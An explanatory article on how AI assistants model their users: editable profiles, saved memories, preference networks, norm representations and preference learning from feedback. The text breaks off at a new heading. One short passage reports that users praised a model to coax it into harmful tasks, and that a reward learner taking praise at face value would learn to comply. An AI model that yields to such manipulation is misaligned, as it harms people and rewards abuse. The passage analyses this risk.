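# Editable user profiles and learned preferences in AI assistants

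## What does it mean for an assistant to have a model of its user?

A user model is the information a computer system holds about a person and uses to adapt its behaviour to them. The idea is decades older than chatbots. A program that recommends novels needs some information about the reader, and an AI assistant that gives two people different answers to the same question must be using something about each of them. That information may be a paragraph the person wrote or a few hundred numbers that nobody can interpret. Its form largely determines what the person can do when the model is wrong.

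Early researchers defined the term more narrowly. *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems* (Kass and Finin, 1989) adopts Wahlster and Kobsa's definition of a user model as a knowledge source inside the system that contains "explicit assumptions on all aspects of the user" relevant to the system's behaviour. Read strictly, this excludes some systems that the broader definition covers, namely those that have learned a person's habits as numbers and never state an assumption.

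An explicit user model consists of words, rules or labelled fields that a person can read and change. An implicit user model consists of learned numbers that no one can read directly. An inference is a belief about the user that the system derived and the user did not state. ("Belief" is a loose word to use of a program. It means only that the system holds a proposition, or behaves as if it did.)

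### Where a language model can hold facts about a person

Today's assistants run on language models. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each fragment that could come next. It produces an answer by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Its weights, often billions of numbers set during training, determine those probabilities. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) stresses that the weights stay frozen once training ends, so the model does not go on learning from the people who chat with it. Lin treats "it remembers everything about me" and "it remembers nothing" as versions of the same mistake. Neither accounts for where a given product stores information and how it reuses it.

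An assistant can hold information about its user in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. This text includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the product adds. The information can also be kept in a store outside the model. Retrieval searches this store for relevant passages and copies them into the context window. The search often relies on embedding vectors, lists of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector can represent a person in the same way. Information about the user can also be held in activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with each input.

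### One user, six forms

Maya, an invented user, is vegetarian at home but eats fish when travelling. She wants short answers at work, never wants a non-refundable booking, and does not want her divorce mentioned. These are different kinds of fact. Her diet depends on where she is, and her preference for short answers depends on what she is doing, but the booking rule has no exceptions. The request about her divorce is awkward for any memory system, because a note never to mention the divorce also records that there was one.

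The simplest form is a set of instructions that Maya writes herself. She types four sentences into a settings field, and the product places them in the context window at the start of every conversation. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a survey of personalization methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes this as letting users add to the system prompt, the standing text that accompanies every query. The conditions stay intact because Maya phrased them, but she has to think of them first.

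A saved memory is a separate written item about the user that an assistant stores and can load into later conversations. After some months, Maya's list might include "Is vegetarian", "Enjoyed grilled sea bass in Lisbon" and "Prefers refundable bookings". She may have asked the assistant to save some of these, and it may have saved others unprompted. Each is defensible alone, but the first two look contradictory together, and the third weakens "never" to "prefers".

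A memory summary is an overview of the user that the system writes from past conversations and other sources, and shows to the user. Maya's might read: "Maya is a mostly vegetarian professional who travels often and likes concise answers. She recently went through a divorce." This summary presents her preference for concise answers about work as a general one, and it mentions her divorce, which she wanted left alone.

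With search over past chats, no statement about Maya exists until she asks something. When she asks for a dinner suggestion in Porto, the product retrieves old passages that resemble the request, and the language model draws a conclusion from them. If the search retrieves the sea bass conversation, she gets suggestions for fish restaurants. A slightly different wording might retrieve her lentil recipes instead. Her old chats contain no line about fish and travel that she could correct.

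A per-user vector compresses a user's behaviour into one list of numbers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on data from one person or group and runs alongside the shared model. Neither has a separate entry for a particular preference, such as a dislike of fish. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) contrasts such a vector with a profile in ordinary language, from which a user can delete a dislike that the system inferred wrongly. Piskala (2026), in *MAPLE*, a proposed design for personalized assistants, similarly says that text is transparent and easy to correct, while an adapter makes the adaptation feel native but less transparent. Adapters for individuals were still unusual when Sampson and Bogen wrote, and they found that developers mostly used this kind of training for groups of users or for subject areas.

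An assistant may also model its user in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. If Maya sends three terse messages about a spreadsheet, the activations may carry some trace of "busy, at work", enough to shorten the replies. This trace isn't written down and ordinarily disappears when the session ends. Some research systems keep such states for later use, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls latent memory. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) credits latent memory with preserving fine detail without lengthening the prompt, but describes it as largely opaque.

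Most working systems combine several of these forms, as Piskala notes, so one system could easily hold four records of Maya's diet that don't match.

### Stated, readable, editable

Discussions of user models often conflate three questions: whether the user stated the content or the system inferred it, whether a person can read it, and whether the user can change it.

Some of the confusion comes from the words "explicit" and "implicit", which have been used in several senses. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, one of the founding papers of the field, distinguished explicit models, which the user constructs, from implicit ones, which the system abstracts from the user's behaviour. Kass and Finin later complained that Rich's usage mixed how a system acquires a model with whether the model can change afterwards. More recently, *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "explicit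 memory" for any distinct store with defined operations for reading and writing, even one made of learned parameters. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), explicit preferences are the ones a user states directly.

In practice, a user model can be explicit without being written by the user. A memory summary, for example, is readable but inferred. Rich's program Grundy, which recommended novels, also inferred explicit entries. When a new user typed the name John, it activated a stereotype for men and filled in a fairly high tolerance for violence and a negative interest in romance. Each entry explicitly recorded an attribute, a value, a confidence rating and a justification, even though John had stated none of these preferences.

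Preferences that users state outright can also be stored in a form people can't read. Xu and colleagues list embeddings and reward vectors (numbers that weight different goals) among the ways to represent such preferences. Maya could tick a box to avoid non-refundable bookings, and the system could keep her answer only as a shift in a vector.

| Form | Stated or inferred | Can Maya read it? | Can she change it? |
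|---|---|---|---|
| Her own instructions | Stated | Yes | Yes, word by word |
| Saved memories | Either | Yes | Item by item, if the product allows it |
| Memory summary | Mostly inferred | Yes | Depends on the product, and the system may rewrite it |
| Search over past chats | Her words, with conclusions inferred at each request | The chats, but not the conclusions | She can delete a chat, if the product allows it |
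| Vector or adapter | Usually inferred | No | By a reset or by behaving differently |
| Activations in one conversation | Inferred | No | Only by writing something new |

Both what users state and what a system infers about them can be wrong. Rich chose inference, citing psychological experiments in which people reported poorly on their own thinking and adding that users find it annoying to build models of themselves. Maya is sincere when she says "I'm vegetarian", but the statement is false when she is in Lisbon. Inference can go wrong because behaviour rarely reveals why someone acted. Piskala gives the example of an engineer who always skips introductions. A system may conclude that she prefers directness, when she was only short of time.

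### Scrutable, faithful, contestable

A list of four thousand saved memories is readable, but hardly anyone would check it. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, call language scrutable when it is "both short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly". They impose a length limit, acknowledging that a longer summary can capture more of a person's tastes but takes more effort to inspect. A short profile can still be unclear. Judy Kay, in *Learner Control* (2001), gives the example of a student who opens the model that a mathematics tutor keeps of her and finds an entry for "minuend". If she does not know that the word means the number from which another is subtracted, she cannot judge or correct the entry.

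A displayed profile is faithful when it matches what actually drives the assistant's behaviour, which is a separate matter from whether the profile is true. Suppose Maya's page reads "vegetarian at home, eats fish when travelling", but her recommendations come from a vector built from a year of restaurant clicks. She would approve the page, yet it would tell her nothing about the next recommendation. Radlinski and colleagues want to prevent this by design, with a recommender that personalizes solely from the readable summary. This would exclude hidden sources of information about her, but the process still wouldn't be fully legible, because the weights determine what a model does with a word like "vegetarian".

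Contestability is the user's ability to see a belief the system holds about them, learn its basis, dispute it, and have the dispute change what the system does, so a faithful display is not enough. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) illustrates the need to learn a belief's basis with Jane, who reads a personalized newspaper and wonders about its view of her interest in Flipper films. Jane should be able to find both the value in her model and the record behind it, which might show that she rated several such films highly and ordered others online. She could then dispute the inference if, for example, she had ordered the films for a child.

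Scholars of automated decisions disagree about how much the word "contestability" should cover. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits it to information that a person can use to demand the reversal of an unfavourable decision, and distinguishes information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that wrong facts about the person can be enough to overturn a decision if correcting them would change the outcome. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) describes a broader concept that includes audits of the system and control over the input data.

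The wider notion probably suits assistants better. A loan refusal is a single decision, but a user model affects hundreds of small ones, and withdrawing one restaurant suggestion doesn't correct the faulty line in the model. Maya is also the best source on whether she eats fish abroad, while everyone, including the loan applicant, can only guess whether the applicant would have repaid.

A user might want to dispute more than a profile's accuracy. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), on companion-like agents with long-term memory, observes that people may feel misunderstood when an agent remembers something wrongly, and manipulated when it draws conclusions about them out of sight. Even an accurate memory can seem intrusive if the agent brings it up at a bad time. Maya would want a line about her divorce removed even if it were true, readable and faithful.

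### From learning assistants to chatbot memory

Research laboratories were running assistants that learned from their users by the early 1990s. At the MIT Media Laboratory, Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, built a mail clerk and a calendar manager that stored each situation with the action the user took, then compared new situations with the stored ones. The program suggested an action above one level of confidence and acted without asking above a higher one, and the user set both levels. Maes and Kozierok judged that having users write their own rules would demand too much insight and upkeep. Their program could justify a suggestion by pointing to similar past cases, but it had no profile for users to read. At the University of Sydney, Kay developed software for building user models that their owners can view and check. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling*,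 from the mid-1990s, presents this software, with a text-editor coach and a film adviser as test cases. According to Kobsa's *Generic User Modeling Systems* (2001), the toolkit attached to each piece of information a list of evidence for and against it, with the source and time of each item.

Web shops took a different approach. Kobsa reports that by the end of the decade they were matching each visitor's clicks and purchases against other people's, and often adapted to observed behaviour without representing the interests behind it. Embedding vectors became a common way to represent users in recommendation systems. Language models made readable profiles practical again because they can both write a description of a person and act on one, and Radlinski and colleagues built their 2022 proposal on that ability. By 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini could carry details from earlier chats into new ones,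 and Claude accepted written preferences. Numeric profiles are still in use. Sampson and Bogen describe assistants that compress a user's behaviour into numbers behind the scenes and supply these alongside the prompt, and they warn that it can be hard to determine which characteristics such a profile has captured.

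## How does an explicit model of goals, preferences and norms work?

A program cannot use all the sentences in Maya's settings field in the same way, even though they look alike. "Short answers at work" ranks some replies above others, while "never book anything non-refundable" rules an action out. If she adds "get me to Porto by Friday evening", that describes a state the assistant should bring about. Computer scientists built separate formal tools for these kinds of statement, mostly before language models existed. The tools are still useful for showing how much an ordinary sentence leaves unspecified.

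A goal is a state to reach. A preference is an ordering of options. A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission, together with the conditions under which it applies and any exceptions. The differences are clearest when the assistant can't give Maya everything. If no flight arrives by Friday evening, the assistant cannot reach the goal and should tell her. If every quiet restaurant is full, it can settle for a noisy one, because quiet is only a preference. If the only hotel left is non-refundable and a norm prohibits such bookings, it should book nothing.

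### A goal inside a planning agent

In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a program uses three stores of information to choose its actions. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) illustrates the model with air-traffic management. Beliefs describe the likely state of the environment, such as the wind, and may be wrong. Desires are the objectives and their priorities. They can conflict, for example when landing one aircraft on time would reduce the number the runway can handle. Intentions are the course of action the program has currently chosen.

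A stored intention lets a program continue its plan by default and reconsider only after a significant change. A program that reconsidered everything at each step would spend its time deliberating, and conditions might change before it finished, but if it never reconsidered, it would carry out plans that no longer made sense.

For Maya's trip, the beliefs might include that there is a direct flight on Friday at 14:10 with seats left. The desire is a test that a future state passes if Maya is in Porto and the time is no later than 20:00 on Friday. The intention is to book that flight and then a hotel.

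Rao and Georgeff also distinguish agents by what makes them abandon an intention. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its plan. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs, so it gives up on the 14:10 flight once the seats sell out. An open-minded agent also accepts changes to its desires. Maya needs an open-minded agent, because either of the others could still book the flight after she deleted the Porto goal from her profile.

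This theory uses a formal logic, but Rao (1996), introducing the agent language AgentSpeak(L), observed that implemented systems tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures because reasoning in the full logic was too complex. In such a system, Maya's goal is an entry in a list. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies this scheme to language models. The model may generate possible beliefs and draft plans, but ordinary software selects which candidate goals become intentions, using filters such as a feasibility check or a person's approval.

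BDI does not cleanly separate goals from the other kinds of statement. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) counts goals, preferences and values as desires, and *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* also includes budgets and compliance rules in that category. Representing Maya's diet or her booking rule precisely requires something more specific.

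### Her food rule as a conditional preference

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents preferences that depend on circumstances. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) designed it in *CP-Nets* for people who can say which of two things they like better but can't express the preference in numbers. For each feature of a decision, the user first names its "parents", the other features that could change her preference about it. She then ranks the feature's possible values for every combination of parent values. The network is a diagram with an arrow from each parent to the feature it affects and a table of rankings for each feature.

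Maya's dish depends on where she is. Suppose her wine also depends on the dish, as in the dinner examples that Boutilier and colleagues use. The arrows run from place to dish to wine, and the tables are short:

| Feature | Condition | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Dish | At home | Vegetarian over fish |
| Dish | Travelling | Fish over vegetarian |
| Wine | Dish is fish | White over red |
| Wine | Dish is vegetarian | Red over white |

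A program finds the best dinner by following the arrows. The assistant doesn't choose where Maya is, so it takes "travelling" as given, then reads off fish and then white wine.

Each row carries the condition "all else being equal". Formally, let $z$ be the place, $d_1$ and $d_2$ two dishes, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ any two settings of the remaining features. Writing $\succeq$ for "is at least as good as", the network requires that

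$$d_1 r_1 z \succeq d_2 r_1 z \quad \text{if and only if} \quad d_1 r_2 z \succeq d_2 r_2 z.$$

If Maya prefers the vegetarian dish at home in a cheap restaurant, she also prefers it at home in an expensive one. The row doesn't imply that she prefers every vegetarian dinner to every fish dinner. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant tables that were otherwise similar, and people seem to mean most everyday preferences this way.

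Ten features with two values each produce 1,024 possible dinners, too many for anyone to rank. If the preference for each feature depends on at most two others, each feature's table needs at most four rows, so forty rows are enough for all ten features.

Filling in the tables also raises questions that only Maya can answer. "Eats fish when travelling" could mean that she prefers fish when travelling, or that she only tolerates it where vegetarian food is scarce, in which case the second row is backwards. She might also be indifferent. The definition of a CP-net allows such ties, but Boutilier and colleagues leave them out of their algorithms because a network with ties may be inconsistent. And "vegetarian at home" could be a strict rule, which belongs in a different structure.

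A second limitation of CP-nets, which Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge, is that they do not settle trade-offs. Suppose Maya prefers quiet to noisy and cheap to expensive, and must choose between a quiet, expensive restaurant and a noisy, cheap one. Her separate rankings don't determine which restaurant she prefers. She would have to give each feature a numerical weight, and the model would need the stronger assumption that each feature contributes its own fixed amount to a restaurant's total score.

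### Her booking rule as a prohibition

Norms need fields for who is bound, what action the rule covers and when it applies. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a standard from the body that maintains the web's technical specifications, provides them. Its authors had licences for digital content in mind, such as permission to play a film, but the structure adapts easily. In Maya's rule, the issuer is Maya, the recipient is the assistant, the action is "book", the target is any reservation, and the constraint is "refundable equals false". An ODRL prohibition disallows the action whenever all its constraints hold:

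$$\text{refundable}(x) = \text{false} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{book}(x) \text{ is prohibited}.$$

A permission has the same form and can include a duty as a precondition. Maya might let the assistant buy train tickets under €50 without asking her if it checks her calendar first. A €30 non-refundable ticket would then fall under both this permission and her prohibition. ODRL's "conflict" field sets which takes precedence. In the standard's own example, permissions override prohibitions, so Maya would need the opposite setting. A prohibition can also include a remedy, a duty that arises if someone breaks the rule. Maya's could require the assistant to cancel the booking at once and tell her.

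The same notation can represent both preferences and norms. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses preference networks to represent norms about what should happen after someone violates another norm. Maya's version would rank a refundable booking first, a non-refundable one that the assistant cancels immediately second, and a non-refundable one that it keeps last. This ranking helps the assistant correct a mistake, but it doesn't stop the assistant from choosing the last option when that's the only one available.

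### The case for ordinary language

Hardly anyone will draw a CP-net for their assistant. Radlinski and colleagues propose basing recommendations on a short text profile instead. One program turns ratings, reviews or past behaviour into a summary of limited length. The user can rewrite any part of it, and a second program then ranks items using only that summary.

In their example, free editing lets a user express preferences that star ratings would mostly convey badly or not at all. From a few film ratings, a system might write that she likes science fiction and films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies. She removes the prison films, which the system plausibly but wrongly generalized from *The Shawshank Redemption*, and explains that she does enjoy "more refined" romantic comedies. She adds that she wants positive science fiction, especially at the end of the week, and that she likes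 Pixar films but has seen them all.

Radlinski and colleagues expect several benefits. A user could remove a passing interest that would otherwise fill her recommendations for months. She could describe what she wants to watch in future, even if it differs from what she has watched before. New users could write a paragraph instead of rating dozens of items, and take that paragraph to another service.

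The paper's evidence for feasibility is a small demonstration. The researchers gave LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter language model that they had not trained for recommendation, three sample descriptions with matching films and then a new description. It returned mostly sensible films, with reasons that echoed the user's wording. Each description covered a single taste, such as funny films about space exploration, so the demonstration didn't test a full profile with conditions and dislikes. Later studies offer more evidence on whether recommendations from text profiles are as accurate as those from numeric ones.

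An earlier system by Balog and colleagues shows why the word "solely" matters in the proposal. It used templates to write sentences about a user's tastes, saying, for example, that the user doesn't like one kind of film unless it is also another kind. Users could delete parts of these sentences. But the recommender also used numerical weights that the sentences left out, so they only partly reflected how it recommended films.

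### From a remark to a restaurant

A text profile still needs supporting software. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a design for assistants that work across phones, cars and homes, treats memory as a life cycle in which every transition can lose or distort information. Suppose Maya says in a chat on 4 March, "I'm vegetarian, though I do eat fish when I'm travelling."

First, a language model reads the conversation, decides whether the remark describes something lasting, and writes an entry. The natural summary of Maya's remark, "Is vegetarian", would leave out the half of her sentence that makes her case unusual. A separate field for conditions makes such omissions easier to notice.

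Next it records where the entry came from, when, and how far it reaches. A usable record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | Vegetarian |
| Exception | Eats fish when travelling |
| Kind | Preference (strict rule not ruled out) |
| Source | Maya's own words, chat of 4 March |
| Scope | Meals |
| Status | Stated by Maya |

Scope is often the hardest field to fill, since people leave it out and behaviour doesn't reveal it. Radlinski and colleagues give the example of someone whose choices change on a trip. After one trip, a system might record the context as "when in Hawaii", but after several, "when on vacation" may be the better description. From Maya's sea bass dinner alone, the assistant could equally well conclude that she eats fish in Lisbon, abroad, or near the sea.

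Radlinski and colleagues suggest storing the profile in two parts, one for preferences the user has expressed or confirmed and one for inferences awaiting confirmation. Maya's remark goes into the first. The assistant's inference from her restaurant searches that she likes Portuguese food stays in the second until she approves it. The assistant can then explain which part a recommendation drew on.

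The system must later retrieve the entry when it is relevant. A search for similar text will probably connect "where should I eat tonight?" with a note about diet, but it is less dependable for norms. The booking rule matters for "Find me the cheapest way to Porto", even though that request has little in common with a sentence about refunds. A safer design loads prohibitions according to the action, so any step that spends money would load the booking rule, however Maya phrased her request.

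When the assistant applies the profile, it should first use norms to rule out options. It then checks which of the remaining options would reach the goal and ranks those by preference. Many language-model assistants have no such fixed order. Xu and colleagues describe a personalized agent as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$, meaning that the probability of each action $a_t$ depends on the current situation $s_t$, the agent's internal state $h_t$ and the user's preferences $p_u$. Even if $p_u$ is a readable paragraph, it is one of three inputs, and the formula doesn't prevent the other two from outweighing it.

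Entries will also conflict, as "Is vegetarian" and the later "Enjoyed grilled sea bass in Lisbon" did among Maya's saved memories. If the newest entry takes priority, the assistant starts suggesting fish at home. If what the user stated takes priority over what the system inferred, it stops suggesting fish altogether. Giving priority to the more specific entry works here, provided that the system recorded the sea bass as a travel meal. Explicitly marking one entry as replacing another is more reliable than any of these default rules. In ODRL, a policy can include a field that names its replacement, and software that finds this field must treat the old policy as void and fetch the new one.

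If Maya still gets a suggestion for a steakhouse, the entry may be missing, the search may have failed to retrieve it, or the language model may have had it in the context window and not used it. *Mi-Memory* proposes a trace at each stage so that engineers can tell these failures apart. A list of saved memories would show Maya only whether the entry is missing.

### How one edit changes the choice

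Weights make the effect of an edit easy to calculate. Suppose the assistant gives each restaurant a match between 0 and 1 for every item in Maya's profile, multiplies each match by the item's weight and adds the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$ and $m_i$ is the restaurant's match on that item.

| Profile item | Weight | Match, restaurant A | Match, restaurant B |
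|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cheap | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | **0.47** | **0.68** |

Restaurant A gets 0.12 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.47, and B gets 0.54 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.68, so the assistant recommends B. Maya then goes travelling and cuts the vegetarian weight to 0.1, leaving the other weights unchanged. A falls to 0.37 and B to 0.23, so the assistant now recommends A.

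A smaller edit would not have changed which restaurant ranked first. The two restaurants tie when the vegetarian weight is 0.3, so a cut from 0.6 to 0.4 leaves B ahead by 0.50 to 0.43, and Maya could reasonably conclude that the assistant had ignored her. A plain weighted sum also has only one weight for "vegetarian", whereas her CP-net had one ranking for home and another for travel. She would have to change the weight at the start of every trip or keep two sets of weights.

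*Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Li, Van den Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender for news and books, built by researchers at Amazon, that uses the same kind of sum. A profile is a list of interests in plain language, which the system weights to fit what the person clicked and what they saw but skipped. The user can read the interests, but the system computes each match by comparing learned embedding vectors for the interest and the article.

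Li and colleagues tested whether edits to such a profile take effect. They altered the news profiles of 100 users across five topics. After they added an interest, such as breaking news about local government decisions, an average of 88% of users received recommendations for related articles. The share ranged from 84% for local news to 93% for politics. After they removed a topic, 15% of users still received articles about it.

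These figures are encouraging, but the researchers made the edits themselves, using phrases suited to the system, and users might choose less effective wording. The results also lack a rate from before the edits, so some of the 88% may already have been getting such articles. The formula explains the leftover 15%, because deleting an interest removes its term from the sum but doesn't count against the topic. One sample profile in the paper includes "Sports Personality Legal Scandals", and an entry like that could keep athletes in the news feed of someone who had deleted sports. The system can't represent dislikes, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

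A norm can exclude an option entirely, which even a very large weight cannot do. Suppose restaurant B demands a non-refundable deposit and A does not. With the original weights, Maya's booking rule removes B before any scoring, and A wins with 0.47. If the assistant instead treated refundability as a fourth preference, with a weight of 0.2 and a match of 1 for A and 0 for B, A would rise to 0.67 but B would stay at 0.68, and the assistant would pay the deposit that Maya had said never to pay. A weight above 1 would put every refundable option ahead of every non-refundable one, because the other three weights add up to only 1. But if B were the only restaurant with a free table, the assistant would still choose it, whereas the prohibition would make it return no restaurant.

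A language model that has read the rule may not apply it reliably. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, assigns this job to conventional software. The user approves constraints in advance on a screen that no language model controls. The agent later assembles a purchase and presents it with those constraints. The merchant must check each one in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input, and reject the purchase if any check fails. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists constraints such as a range for the amount and a set of permitted payees. A sample message in AP2's *A2A Extension* resembles Maya's rule. It combines a request for "cool red shoes" with a field that requires refundability and a date on which the authorization expires.

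### Where written rules fall short

An explicit model can only use what someone has put into it, and people leave out a great deal. Boutilier and colleagues doubted that users would have the patience, or sometimes the ability, to describe their preferences in detail. Radlinski and colleagues report that people tend to describe their taste in films loosely, with remarks like "I like sci-fi", and rarely mention the directors and actors that experts would use. Xu and colleagues say that explicit preferences in general carry a lot of information but are few in number. People's choices, which economists call their revealed preferences, can also contradict their stated preferences, so Maya may sincerely reject a profile that accurately describes her behaviour.

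The assistant could ask Maya about her preferences. It could offer her several ready-made phrases, since choosing one takes less effort than writing one. It could also ask only when the answer could change its recommendation. In the restaurant example, asking whether her vegetarian weight is 0.5 or 0.6 is useless because B wins either way, but asking whether she is travelling could reverse the result. Radlinski and colleagues suggest explicit questions and phrase suggestions, though they don't test them. They also cite studies of people asking others for recommendations, in which conveying a preference can take many rounds of clarification. Few users would answer that many questions every time they chose a restaurant.

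Some older evidence counts against relying on edits. Radlinski and colleagues cite information-filtering systems, described in the 1960s, whose users could edit their own profiles but failed to improve the results. Those profiles consisted of keywords, and Radlinski and colleagues think ordinary language is worth trying. That seems fair, but users who can't predict what an edit will do may be no better off for being able to write it as a sentence.

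Rules also miss exceptions. Maya was thinking of hotels when she wrote "never non-refundable", but the last train home on a Sunday may come only with a non-refundable €12 ticket. If the assistant enforces the rule strictly, she misses the train. A narrower rule, say for bookings over €50, would avoid the problem, though few people foresee such cases. Corrections can supply the exceptions later. In an example from *Mi-Memory*, an assistant has been reminding a parent about a child's training bag, and the parent explains that the child keeps spare shoes at school, so only a missing jersey warrants a reminder. The system should store this as a refinement of the reminder rule. For purchases, AP2 also has a mode in which the user approves the final transaction in person, which would let Maya make an exception to her own rule. Rules can also become outdated, which is harder to notice because their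 text stays the same.

The system also has to interpret what people write. Some people who call themselves vegetarian eat fish, and "quiet" can mean different things to a parent of toddlers and a librarian. Because the text is so short, one misreading affects a large share of the system's information about a person. Radlinski and colleagues point out that "Star Wars" could refer to a film, a series or a whole fictional universe, and that a small change of wording should not change the recommendations much. They propose that a system should flag ambiguous phrases and state its assumptions, for example that it takes "quiet" to mean no live music.

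Deterministic checks move this difficulty but don't remove it. Before software can enforce Maya's rule, something has to translate her sentence into a field and a value. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the constraints, and the user's approval is the safeguard against a bad translation. Under the specification, this agent is expected to be a language model. The safeguard works if Maya reads the screen and understands it. The check also depends on the merchant's data. If a hotel marks a booking as refundable but charges a 90% cancellation fee, the software will approve the booking.

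Another reply is for the assistant to show its sources. If it attaches "because you said on 4 March that you eat fish when travelling" to a suggestion, Maya can see which entry it used and correct that entry if it is wrong. Radlinski and colleagues add that an explanation can reveal that a line in the profile is too vague to exclude things she doesn't want. But a language model can get the explanation wrong as well. In their demonstration, the profile described a preference for films in which the murderer is involved from the beginning. The model recommended *Se7en* with an explanation that matched the profile almost word for word, stating that the film reveals its killer at the start, but the killer actually appears much later.

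## How does an assistant learn preferences that nobody wrote down?

Maya never wrote that she dislikes tables, or that she wants a recommendation before the reasons for it. She may not have noticed either preference. An assistant can still learn them from which of two drafts she keeps, what she deletes, when she asks again and when she leaves. It has to treat each action as evidence of a preference and then combine the evidence into numbers that change later answers, and both steps lose information.

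### What an action might mean

| What Maya does | Obvious reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the shorter of two answers | She likes short answers | The longer one contained a mistake |
| Cuts two paragraphs from a drafted email | She likes brief emails | This recipient already knew the background |
| Rephrases her question | The answer was bad | Her first question was unclear |
| Keeps chatting | She is enjoying it | She still doesn't have what she needs |
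| Stops replying | She gave up | She got what she needed |

A choice between two answers is probably the clearest of these signals, since Maya sees both at once. But two answers usually differ in tone, content and accuracy as well as length, and the system has to infer which difference mattered to her. An edit shows exactly what she changed, but not whether she would make the same change in another email.

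Follow-up messages are plentiful but harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labels every message after the first in 109 real conversations, distinguishing praise from four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for missing information. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on the exact kind of feedback was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

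Even praise can mislead. Liu and colleagues studied two chat collections and found that in one of them, many users praised a model to coax it into harmful tasks. A system that rewarded whatever response came before the praise would learn to comply with such requests.

Silence and changes of subject are more ambiguous still. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has a language model label each follow-up as positive or negative feedback. Under its instructions, the model should count moving on to the next stage as positive, but lean towards negative if a message sounds neutral. Counting moving on as positive is reasonable for a task with clear stages, but in an open-ended chat, it could label Maya as satisfied when she has given up on one question and asked another.

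### From choices to numbers

Most of this research converts choices into numbers with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, called its reward. The probability that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98, so the formula allows for people who sometimes choose against their usual taste.

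To learn preferences, the system reverses the calculation and searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. A neural network called the reward model usually computes the reward $r$ from the text of the request and the answer, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. Only the differences between rewards affect the probabilities of the choices, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds that choices carry no information about the scale of rewards, so the rewards learned for two people may differ greatly in size.

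### Six choices against one edit

Suppose Maya's past choices have left the assistant with a learned taste for short answers of strength 2. In other words, a short answer has a reward 2 higher than a long one that is otherwise the same, and the model predicts that she will choose it with probability 0.88. She then starts a new job, needs full explanations, and picks the long answer every time. After each contrary choice, the system updates the strength $w$:

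$$w \leftarrow w - 0.5\,\sigma(w).$$

This rule follows from the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of the long answer is $1 - \sigma(w)$, and the derivative of its logarithm is $-\sigma(w)$, so the rule moves $w$ a small distance in the direction that makes Maya's choice more probable. The 0.5 is the step size. A surprising choice moves $w$ further than an expected one. Elo ratings for chess players use an update of the same form, and *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) applies it to rank language models separately for each user.

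| Contrary choice | Probability of "short" beforehand | Strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.53 | −0.14 |

The strength turns negative only after the sixth choice, and even then the model gives the short answer a probability of 0.46. Maya would need to make 22 contrary choices in all before the model learned an equally strong preference for long answers. With a written profile, she could replace "short answers" with "full explanations" in one edit.

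A larger step size would help her here. With a step of 2, two contrary choices would reverse the preference, but a single accidental click would cut its strength from 2 to 0.24. With any fixed step, faster correction means less stability. The example also assumes, optimistically, that Maya keeps getting both versions. An assistant that is 88% sure she wants the short one may stop offering the other, so she could no longer choose it.

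### One reward for everyone

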